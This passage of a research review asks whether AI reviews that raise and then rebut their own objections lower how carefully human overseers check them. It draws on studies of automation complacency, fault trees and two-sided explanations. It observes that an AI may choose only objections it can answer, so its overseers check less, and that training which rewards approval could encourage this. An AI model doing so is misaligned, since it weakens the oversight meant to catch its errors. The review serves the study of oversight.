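Inoculation becomes a better model when the overseer already has a belief to defend. An engineer who has relied on the same AI reviewer for months may treat its reliability as close to a truism, because they believe it firmly and rarely hear anyone question it. Inoculation also roughly fits an overseer who reads the verdict at the top of a review and provisionally accepts it, because the objection then challenges a conclusion they have already adopted. Putting the objection before the verdict would make this less likely, although someone who trusts the AI may assume the change is safe before reading anything.

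There is some evidence from people without a firm view. Vinson describes experiments in which Pryor and Steinfatt included near-neutral beliefs, which people rated between 7 and 9 on the 15-point scale. Refuting the objections used in a later attack made people resist it, whether it came immediately or a week later. Refuting different objections protected them only against an immediate attack, and supportive messages didn't protect them at all. So an overseer might become resistant without a strong prior belief, but their resistance to unanswered objections might not last.

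Pryor and Steinfatt's results for strong beliefs are harder to fit to the theory. All three kinds of message gave complete protection, including the supportive one, which had done badly in McGuire's work. Pryor argued that these beliefs were no longer truisms because students had become familiar with arguments on both sides. McGuire had expected supportive arguments to work better when people already knew that a belief was controversial, because they would then have a reason to pay attention. By that reasoning, an answered objection would add less for an experienced security engineer, who expects code to have faults, than for someone who has never seen the AI miss a fault.

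An overseer may instead start out convinced that the change is unsafe. Compton notes that the parts of an inoculation message swap roles for people who hold the opposite view. The objection agrees with what they already think, and the rebuttal challenges it. For this overseer, the text about the lock is an attempt at persuasion, since there is no approval yet for it to protect.

The kind of criticism matters too. McGuire warned against extending his findings to attacks from friends, peers or an authority who is physically present, because his students had only read authoritative-sounding messages. Overseers often hear criticism from colleagues whose judgement they know. A colleague can also test the change, for example by logging in as one customer and trying to edit another customer's invoice. An overseer who watches that succeed would find it hard to keep believing the change is safe.

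## Why might an answered objection lead a reader to check less, and when is that reasonable?

An answered objection could lead a reader to check less by making the AI system seem fair, making the reader more confident in the answer, suggesting that the checking is already done, or drawing attention away from faults it doesn't mention. It could also prompt the reader to look for problems. Checking less is sometimes reasonable, depending on how often the system attaches an equally convincing answered objection to a wrong answer, but a reader can't tell this from the answer itself.

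The evidence comes from research on shoppers, inspectors, radiologists and car mechanics, and none of it tested answered objections from an AI. But the explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments on AI reviews could tell them apart.

### A fairer source and a surer reader

People tend to find a source more credible when it mentions something against its own case, as research on two-sided advertising found. An overseer who thinks the AI reviewer is fair may therefore see less need to check its work. If so, that trust should carry over to the reviewer's later reviews, and the overseer would check those less too, even if they contained no self-objection. The effect should shrink once the overseer learns that the company's template makes the AI raise an objection every time, because raising one is then no sign of candour.

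Asking overseers how much they trust the AI wouldn't be enough to tell whether an answered objection leads them to check less. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI advice, cites earlier work in which people relied on an AI more while their stated trust stayed the same.

A reader could also become surer without thinking any better of the source. Derek Rucker, a marketing researcher, noticed that some shopping websites sorted customers' feedback into pros and cons and others did not. He, Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol ran five experiments on the difference, described in Kellogg Insight's *What's in a Message Frame?* (2009). People read about a product, such as a bike or a pain reliever. The two versions of each description gave the same information, but one made it clear that the writer had considered negatives as well as positives.

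People liked the product equally after reading either version, but those who read the two-sided version were more certain that their opinion was correct. In one experiment they were also more willing to buy. The researchers' explanation is that people usually worry about negative information they haven't seen. When a source shows that it has considered the negatives, and they are few and minor, people infer that there aren't many more. They may infer this even when the source lists no negatives.

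This could matter a lot for oversight, because two overseers might both lean towards approving the billing change, but only the one who feels unsure opens the file that handles permissions. The small average effects on persuasion could therefore understate the effect on checking. That is an inference, since Rucker and colleagues measured willingness to buy, not whether people looked for more information. Kellogg Insight also reports the direction of the effect but not its size.

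If overseers check less because they feel certain, layout alone should have that effect. A heading such as "Risks considered" above one trivial risk would reduce checking about as much as a careful rebuttal, and could do so without changing how many overseers approve.

### The impression that someone has already checked

Researchers who study automation distinguish two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies their work to AI systems that audit code. It calls following incorrect advice an error of commission, and missing a problem that the aid didn't flag an error of omission. Approving the billing change would involve both, because the AI gave the wrong verdict and never mentioned permissions.

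In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied errors of omission by asking 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and students had to move a small window across each one to see it clearly, so the researchers could record how much of the board they uncovered. Half the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects.

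In the first three-quarters of the session, the robot's marks covered all 72 defects. In the last quarter they covered 19 of 24. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the 5 unmarked defects, and students working with the robot found 3.3.

The students with the robot uncovered about as much of each board as the others and spent about as long on it. They also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students looked less attentively. They compare them to airline pilots in an earlier study, most of whom looked at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

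The evidence for the difference isn't strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would put it slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers had predicted the direction, which makes a one-sided test easier to defend, but the experiment needs repeating with more people. If the result holds up, companies that monitor their overseers by logging which files they open and for how long could see normal logs while the overseers miss more faults.

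People sometimes check less when they can see the results of an earlier check. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, ran two experiments that simulated two people reading mammograms in turn. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither showed any sign of reduced effort. When the marks were visible, second inspectors searched for less time than first inspectors. With the marks to help them, they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so the second inspection was useful even when the second inspector put in less effort.

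In a document-checking experiment that Cymek also describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader had been highly reliable, but not when that reader had been less reliable. People seem to adjust their effort to what they know about the earlier check, which is sensible if they judge that check correctly.

An answered objection makes this hard to do. Suppose one inspector finds 70% of faults. If a second inspector is just as good and their mistakes are independent, together they find 91%:

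$$1 - (1 - 0.7)^2 = 0.91$$

The second inspector catches 70% of what the first one missed. But in the billing review, the same AI wrote the verdict and chose the objection, so it is likely to overlook permissions both times. An overseer who treats the answered objection as a second inspection gives it too much weight, because it largely repeats the first.

Research on automation also gives a reason to expect open objections to do less harm here, since they leave the decision to the overseer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared tools for checking AI answers, draws on findings that automating information gathering often helps people, but automating the decision tends to make them complacent and worse at detecting errors.

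This explanation predicts that the argument in the rebuttal hardly matters, so a bare line such as "Simultaneous edits: checked" should reduce checking nearly as much as a full rebuttal. The reduction should also grow as the AI builds a good record, and mostly disappear if the overseer learns that the AI wrote its reply without opening the code.

### Faults that the answer leaves out

An overseer who reads about the lock might not think of permissions. The classic evidence for this is an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with six main branches (such as the battery and the ignition system) and a seventh for "all other problems".

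Some people saw the full tree and others saw a version with three branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each cause on their tree. People who saw the shorter version should have put the missing causes under "all other problems", making that share much larger. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Who, and which tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would allow for the missing branches |
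| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Although the instructions warned that the list of causes was probably incomplete, students who saw a tree without the ignition system mostly spread its failures across the remaining causes. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start in the first place. This second result is more worrying for oversight because a review that discusses only one risk could make the whole change seem safer, even to an overseer who knows there must be others.

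Expertise helps somewhat. When the same three branches were missing, the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved about 16%. These are rough estimates, since the two groups of mechanics had 13 and 16 people. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as everyone else, but their figures suggest a larger difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. A security engineer is more likely than a new programmer to think of permissions unprompted, but may still underrate everything the review leaves out.

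People may have understandable reasons for overlooking causes that are missing from a fault tree. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: availability, which means that people judge causes by how easily they come to mind; ambiguity, since it may be unclear which branch a fault belongs under; and credibility. Under the credibility explanation, someone who trusts the source of a fault tree could reasonably assume that it includes the main causes, and would go wrong in this experiment only because the researchers had removed some on purpose.

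If omission is the problem, leaving the objection open won't solve it. A reader told to "check whether the lock covers this path" is no more likely to think about permissions than one who reads a paragraph explaining that the lock does cover it. Adding the question "Who is allowed to edit an invoice?" should help a great deal, even if the AI doesn't answer it. The explanations based on fairness, certainty and finished checking don't predict that pattern.

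### Stopping after the first find

In a related problem that radiologists call satisfaction of search, someone who has found one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026, *Satisfaction of search*) asked 60 people without medical training to find semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests. They found a faint face 58.3% of the time when it was alone, but 48.1% of the time when the picture also contained an obvious one. Among 18 radiologists, the rate fell from 68.5% to 50.0%.

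People who missed the faint face had also stopped searching sooner if they had already found an obvious one. They searched for an average of 12.8 seconds in that case, compared with 16.5 seconds when the faint face was the only one. People who searched longer after finding the first face tended to spot more of the faint ones. Hollingworth and colleagues conclude that stopping early was a substantial cause of the misses.

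Early stopping probably isn't the only reason people miss a second target after finding the first. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews decades of research and finds mixed support for that explanation. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Finding the first target may use up attention, or it may prepare people to look for more of the same kind.

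Adamo and colleagues also separate two patterns. In some studies, people found fewer of the second abnormalities but raised as many false alarms as before, which is a loss of discrimination. In others, false alarms fell too because people had become more reluctant to report anything, which is a change in criterion. The first pattern was more common in early studies that used film and the second in later studies that used digital images, but nobody has a good explanation for the change.

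The comparison with an answered objection is loose because the radiologist has found a real abnormality, whereas the programmer has only read about a collision that can't happen. Satisfaction of search applies better to an open objection that turns out to be right. If the lock really were broken, the overseer would follow the AI's suggestion, find the problem and send the change back without checking permissions. An answered objection would have the same effect only if reading about a search feels like completing one.

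AI systems can still help reviewers by pointing to specific problems. Doctors reading video of the small bowel missed 211 of 1,550 lesions when reading conventionally, but only 18 when an AI marked suspicious areas, according to *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*. With the AI, they recorded no lesions that it hadn't marked. They may have stopped looking elsewhere, or the AI may have left them almost nothing to find. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a study of liver scans, AI prompts even seemed to reduce satisfaction of search by drawing attention to further tumours. These marks helped because most of them were in the right places. An AI that raises only the objection about the lock doesn't help a reader find problems with permissions.

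### Objections that make people look harder

An objection can also make a reader more careful. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement*, ran two experiments with 150 people. One looked at how people assess new evidence on a social issue they already have a view about, and the other at how they test an impression of someone's personality. People tend to favour what they already believe in both situations. Getting them to consider the opposite reduced this bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

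The study prompted people to consider the opposite possibility in two ways, with an explicit instruction and with materials that made that possibility more noticeable. The success of the second method is encouraging because an AI's answer is also material that a person reads. An objection in the right place might lead an overseer to ask how else the change could fail.

There is also a little evidence about time. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites a study in which people spent longer on each decision when a peer's second opinion often disagreed with the AI. But the peer was a separate person, and nobody resolved the disagreement for them. An AI that raises an objection and immediately answers it leaves the reader little time to consider the opposite. The answer might later help an overseer dismiss a colleague's criticism, but it could also keep the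 overseer from looking for objections of their own.

Open objections should therefore increase checking more than answered ones do. If people are considering the opposite, they should also find more faults that the AI didn't mention. An overseer who starts with the lock and goes on to test permissions has begun to question the verdict, while one who just spends an extra ten minutes on the lock has only followed a suggestion. An answered objection could also lead an overseer to question the verdict, if they distrust the reply or the objection reminds them of a similar bug.

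These effects can all occur together, and some would cancel each other out. An experiment could find no average change in checking even if some readers relaxed and checked less while others became suspicious and checked more.

### When checking less is reasonable

Nobody can check everything. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise AI answers, notes that an interface that demands constant checking burdens its users, while one that only signals that an answer has support may falsely reassure them. Many people don't check much anyway. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66% of employees trusted AI outputs without checking them.

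Those figures don't show how many of these people were wrong not to check. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, notes that definitions of complacency generally involve monitoring a system less than one should, resulting in failures. Calling an overseer complacent therefore requires some idea of how much they should have checked.

A simple calculation can supply it. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. It attaches a convincing answered objection to 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 640 right answers and 80 wrong ones with an answered objection. By Bayes' rule, the chance that such an answer is wrong is:

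$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered objection}) = \frac{80}{80 + 640} \approx 0.11$$

The answered objection lowers the chance of error from 20% to about 11%. Its absence raises the chance to 43%, because 120 of the 280 answers without one are wrong.

Now suppose that a missed error causes a loss of 100, and that a check always finds the error but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 15. Without a check, the expected loss is the chance of error multiplied by 100, so checking is worthwhile when that chance is above 15%. At 20%, the expected loss is 20, and a check reduces the total loss by 5 on average. At 11%, the expected loss is about 11, which is less than the 15 lost by checking.

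An overseer of this AI should check only the answers that lack a convincing answered objection. Over the 1,000 answers, this gives a total loss of 12,200, counting both the checks and the missed errors, compared with 15,000 for checking every answer and 20,000 for checking none. The answered objections are useful here, and it is reasonable for the overseer to check less because of them.

But suppose the AI can write equally convincing answered objections for right and wrong answers. If it attaches one to 80% of each, then 160 of the 800 answers with an answered objection are wrong. That is 20%, the same as the error rate among all answers, so all 800 are worth checking. An overseer who believes they are in the first situation skips those checks, at an average loss of 5 each. They have reasoned correctly from a false belief about the AI, and reading one review more carefully won't necessarily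 reveal the mistake.

If an AI attaches an answered objection to 80% of its right answers, skipping the check is worthwhile only if it attaches one to fewer than about 56% of its wrong answers. If the loss from a missed error is 1,000 instead of 100, that figure drops to about 5%. A security hole in a billing system might well cause a loss that large, so an overseer could agree that answered objections are good evidence and still be right to check every time.

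Real checks also miss errors, which lowers their value. Students who inspected circuit boards alone found about 85% of the five defects, while those who worked with the robot found 66%. If 20% of answers are wrong and a check costs 15, a check that finds 85% of errors is worth doing because it prevents an average loss of about 17, but one that finds 66% prevents a loss of only about 13 and isn't. An overseer who keeps opening the files but has stopped paying attention still spends the time but no longer catches enough faults to justify it.

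The calculation also assumes that the person who spends time checking is the one harmed by a missed fault. In practice, the overseer spends the twenty minutes, while the company and its customers suffer most of the damage. Skipping a check can therefore be reasonable for the overseer but bad for the company and its customers.

### What a correct rebuttal rules out

The overseer may be able to confirm that the AI's reply is right, and can do so quickly if the reply names the line with the lock. This rules out a collision but no other fault. Suppose each wrong answer contains one fault, and a fifth of those faults are collisions. Of the 1,000 answers, 40 contain a collision and 160 contain some other fault. Once the overseer knows that this change isn't among the 40, the chance of error is 160 out of 960, or 16.7%. Checking is still worthwhile, but the overseer can skip the lock. The fault-tree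 experiments suggest that people will underestimate the other 160.

How much more the overseer can infer depends on who chose the objection. Suppose someone could raise ten objections to a change like this one, and that if the change is wrong, exactly one of them is correct. Suppose also that nobody can write a convincing reply to a correct objection, but that every other objection has a good answer.

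| Who chooses the objection | Right answers with a convincing reply | Wrong answers with a convincing reply | Chance of error after reading the reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI, which picks one it can answer | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 20% |
| Nobody (a random draw from the ten) | 800 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 18% |
| A colleague who finds the real fault half the time | 800 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 11% |

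The overseer might read the same paragraph about the lock in all three cases. After the colleague's objection, skipping the check would be reasonable, because the colleague was looking for a fault and would often have found one. When the AI has picked an objection it can answer, a good reply is no evidence about whether the other nine have good answers.

An AI can end up in the first row without hiding anything, because the objections that come up most easily may be the ones it dealt with while working out its answer. Training could strengthen this tendency if it rewards the AI for winning approval. But an AI that searched for objections before reaching a verdict, and reported the most serious one it found, would be closer to the colleague.

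An overseer usually can't tell from a single review which of these they have. A company that keeps records could find out by checking past answers now known to be right or wrong, and comparing how often each kind came with a convincing answered objection. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever the AI or its work changed. A good record isn't a guarantee, since the robot in the circuit-board experiment began to miss defects only after a perfect start.

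## Do AI explanations that argue both sides help people catch errors?

People who read an AI's arguments for and against an answer usually accept fewer wrong answers than people who read only the arguments for it. But they often reject more right answers too, so their overall accuracy has improved little or not at all.

In these experiments, nobody answers the case against, so it is an open objection. In the billing example, the programmer would read one paragraph arguing that the change is safe and another arguing that it might not be, and have to choose between them.

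Most of the experiments compare two-sided explanations with ones that argue only for the AI's answer. One-sided explanations tend to make people accept the AI's answer more often without helping them spot mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. It made no clear difference to how often they overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

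### Catching errors at the expense of right answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an early test with ChatGPT, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible, and half were false.

One group read an explanation in which ChatGPT gave its verdict and reasons. The verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. Another group read two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

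| What people read with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and reasons | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

People who read only ChatGPT's explanation for its own answer accepted most of its mistakes, doing worse than chance on the claims it got wrong. Reading explanations for both sides raised accuracy on those claims by 21 percentage points, but lowered it by 14 points on the claims ChatGPT got right.

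The loss outweighs the gain because ChatGPT was usually right. Out of 1,000 claims, it would be wrong about 220. Reading both sides would add about 46 correct judgements on those 220 claims and remove about 109 on the other 780. It would improve overall accuracy only if ChatGPT were wrong about more than 40% of claims. But it could still be worthwhile if a missed error does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

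The same figures allow a rough estimate of how well people told ChatGPT's mistakes from its correct verdicts. If a judgement against ChatGPT's verdict counts as flagging it, discrimination (d') was 0.74 for people who read one side and 0.76 for those who read both, while the criterion (c) fell from 0.76 to 0.23. So the second explanation made people much less inclined to agree with ChatGPT, but hardly any better at knowing when to disagree. With the Wikipedia passages, d' was 0.91, but people took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

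Each group made only about 70 judgements on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so these numbers could easily change in a larger study. Also, only the group that read one side knew which answer ChatGPT favoured, so some of the drop in agreement may have come from hiding the verdict rather than from presenting both sides. That makes the result harder to apply to the billing review, where the overseer knows that the AI considers the change safe.

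Si and colleagues also asked people how they had made their judgements. When people saw explanations for both sides, they most often compared how convincing the two were (42% of responses). In another 27%, they noticed that both explanations led to the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it was told to defend, which was a strong clue that the side was wrong. A model that could argue fluently for either side wouldn't give people that clue.

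Even ChatGPT's explanations didn't always give people a way to tell which side was right. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, the supporting explanation repeated that he was third, while the opposing one said he was fifth. Someone who didn't already know his rank couldn't tell from the explanations which was wrong.

### Arguments for and against compared with reasoning traces

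In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted to study people who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged an AI's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

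One group of 25 people saw only the answer. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answer and one of the following: a supporting explanation, a reasoning trace (the text a model generates while working towards its answer), a summary of the trace, or reasons the answer might be right along with reasons it might be wrong.

The paper includes an example of these two-sided explanations, for a calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly. The case against the answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong in one step, but doesn't show that the AI made any of them. Nothing in the text settles whether any of these mistakes occurred, so the reader has to work that out.

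Palod and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For arguments on both sides, this is 0.677 × 0.409 / 0.591, or about 47%. The table applies the formula to all five groups and adds d' and c. The paper also lists acceptance rates separately, and they differ from these by at most 1.5 percentage points.

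| What people read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Supporting explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

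People who read arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. But they were no more accurate overall than people who read reasoning traces, and the two groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers of traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong. If missed errors are the main worry, the two-sided explanation is the better choice because it made people more cautious than the trace did.

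Palod and colleagues describe traces and supporting explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures for false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, don't fit this conclusion well. False trust was 47.3% with the answer alone, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation. Traces therefore lowered false trust almost as much as the two-sided explanation did, although the paper's introduction says they raised it.

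The researchers attribute the high figure in the group that saw only the answer to people's limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to the groups at random, so knowledge should have been about equally limited in all of them.

Traces lowered false trust because people accepted many more right answers, but people accepted no fewer wrong answers with a trace than with no explanation. This is a concern for a company deciding how to review code, which would want to know how many flawed changes get through.

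Any of these differences could be due to chance. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, two groups would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be unlikely to arise by chance. The two-sided explanation beat the answer alone by less than 7 points and the supporting explanation by less than 12, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

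The effect may also depend on what the reader knows. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 64.0% with arguments on both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 61.5% with both sides and 80.0% with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but an argument against the answer could plausibly make someone who was already right doubt their judgment. Two-sided arguments might therefore hurt an experienced engineer reviewing familiar code more than a newcomer.

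### When the AI is usually right

When an AI is wrong half the time, rejecting an answer is as likely to be right as accepting it, which makes caution look good. Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic mix of right and wrong answers in the first of their two experiments. Their 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from a model that answered about three in four correctly. The researchers told them that the model was usually, but not always, right.

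Everyone first made their own guess. Half then read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. Everyone then talked to the model for as long as they liked and gave a final answer.

Final accuracy was 73% for people who had read the arguments and 69% for people who hadn't, and the arguments didn't significantly increase how much people improved on their first guesses. Neither group did better than the 75% they could have scored by always accepting the model's answer. However, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, without a comparable loss of accuracy when it was right. This is the most encouraging result for open objections in any of these experiments, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, so it needs confirming.

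The arguments also made people less confident in the model. On average, people who had read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer between their first guess and their last, while the others multiplied theirs by five. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 74% with the arguments and about 83% without them. The researchers found no clear sign that this effect depended on whether the model was wrong. People who had read both arguments gave less accurate final probabilities, probably because confidence in a model that is right three times out of four is usually justified.

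An older experiment suggests that the source of the objection may matter. Reingold, Shen and Talati (*Dissenting Explanations*, 2023) asked 178 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A simple classifier gave a verdict on each review and highlighted the words it was based on. Some people also saw a second classifier's opposite verdict, with its own highlighted words. This group agreed with fewer of the first classifier's mistakes than people who saw only the first explanation, but their accuracy wasn't significantly different.

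Another group saw words for and against the verdict, all from the first classifier. They agreed with significantly more of its mistakes than the people who saw the second classifier disagree. This may be because people take an objection more seriously when it comes from another source. It may also be because the second classifier reached the opposite verdict, while the first showed evidence against its own verdict without changing it. A review that raises a doubt about the lock but still calls the change safe is more like the single classifier.

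### Contradictions, sources and whether people look

Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which people had answered correctly despite the model's original mistake. In 40 of them, people had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the right answer by questioning it. In another 20, the model had given the right answer this time. The AI doesn't present a contradiction as a reason for doubt, as it does an open objection, so readers have to notice it themselves.

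In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an invented AI that was right half the time. People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. One of the contradictory explanations claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

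Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Many people also accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, so showing overseers evidence of a problem doesn't guarantee that they will notice it.

Kim and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to put a follow-up question to the AI. For wrong answers without sources, adding an explanation cut the share who wanted to from 65.3% to 27.6%. Wanting to follow up is closer to a measure of scrutiny than agreement is, and the drop suggests that an explanation can satisfy people before they have found the error.

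Links to sources had a better effect. When there was no explanation, they lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d' rising from −0.33 to 0.15. It started below zero because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. Those who did were more accurate, but they may have been more careful to begin with, and the links led to good information.

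People look at evidence more often when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Each verdict appeared on the same page as two evidence documents, which people could open with a click. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

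Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, but with one, only 55% to 57% did. This is direct evidence that reassuring text can reduce checking. But people who read explanations didn't follow the AI's wrong verdicts significantly more often, perhaps because the explanations told them much of what was in the documents. That may also be why they checked less.

One of the two kinds of explanation in this experiment resembles an open objection. It explained how certain the AI was by pointing out which parts of the evidence supported its verdict and which conflicted with it. After reading this kind, 55% of people opened the documents, compared with 57% after reading an ordinary justification of the verdict. This doesn't support the idea that open objections send people to look for themselves, but some people found these explanations confusing, so a clearer objection might do better.

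*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that AI systems should often give people evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation, and let them choose what to examine. Tests of this idea have had mixed results. In the *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) experiment, people classifying house prices made better decisions this way without taking longer, according to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024).

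Kornowicz's own experiment was less encouraging. He asked 375 people to estimate how likely various Germans were to earn more than the median income. One of the five groups could click two buttons to see the evidence for and against. That group had the worst average score, although the differences between groups weren't significant. Only 57 of its 91 members opened both sides every time, even though accurate estimates earned them more money. A programmer with a queue of code changes to review has at least as much reason to skip the arguments against each change.

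### Why answered objections may work differently

None of these experiments compared people who read an objection on its own with people who read the same objection and a reply. The results therefore can't show whether answered objections help people catch errors, and there are reasons to expect them to work differently from unanswered ones.

Unanswered objections seem to reduce agreement with the AI by leaving people with two conclusions to choose between. In the fact-checking experiment, people most often chose by comparing the strength of the two cases. When the AI rebuts the objection, it makes that comparison for them and leads them back to its verdict. This would fit the difference in persuasion research between messages that rebut an opposing argument and messages that leave it unanswered. If people reject more answers after an unanswered objection because they have become more cautious,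 a rebuttal that removes the doubt could also remove the caution.

The objections are also chosen differently. Si and colleagues and Palod and colleagues had a model argue against every answer, including the wrong ones. When an answer was wrong, there was a good case to make against it. An AI that defends its verdict can instead pick an objection it can answer, like the one about the lock.

Even for open objections, these experiments recorded only whether people accepted or rejected each answer, so someone who rejected a wrong answer out of general unease counted as having caught the error.

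The reasoning traces in the exam experiment come closest to answered objections. The trace that Palod and colleagues print includes a doubt about whether a rule the model has just used is always valid, followed by a proof and the conclusion that it is. People who read traces accepted 55% of the wrong answers, while people who read an unanswered case against them accepted 47%. The difference is in the direction we would expect if answered objections reassure people. But a trace also contains the full working for the answer, which could reassure people even if it included no doubts, and with so few judgements the difference could be due to chance.

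## What happens when an AI answer settles its own doubts?

It isn't clear whether people check an AI's answer less when the AI raises and settles its own doubts. A direct test would show readers the same answer with and without an answered objection, and record how much they checked it. A search of recent preprints found no such experiment, although one may exist in a psychology journal or inside an AI company.

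The closest studies varied things such as how confident an AI's reasoning sounded or how the AI replied when a user doubted it. In the most relevant one, people reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident, though they didn't say they trusted it more.

### Doubts in visible reasoning

Some AI systems show users their reasoning traces, which often contain doubts that the model then settles. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, and the ordinary models in 3% to 15%. Admissions of uncertainty appeared in 25% to 85% of the reasoning models' responses and 4% to 28% of the others. These figures suggest that people who read traces will see a lot of self-doubt, but they aren't rates for answered objections, because a correction can change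 the answer, whereas an answered objection leaves it unchanged.

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model works out how much more money a girl needs to buy a $100 wallet. It gets $5, then repeats the arithmetic and gets $5 again. It considers whether it has misread the problem, decides that it hasn't, and solves it again with algebra, which also gives $5.

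In their experiment, 18 people each studied three traces, one as plain text and two as interactive diagrams. For two of the three questions, checking and refinement made up most of the trace (65% and 88% of the steps). Some people said that the repeated self-checks and hesitations made them doubt the answer more. Most of the others said they trusted the answer more because they understood the reasoning. The diagrams made the reasoning easier to follow, so this confidence may have had little to do with the self-checks.

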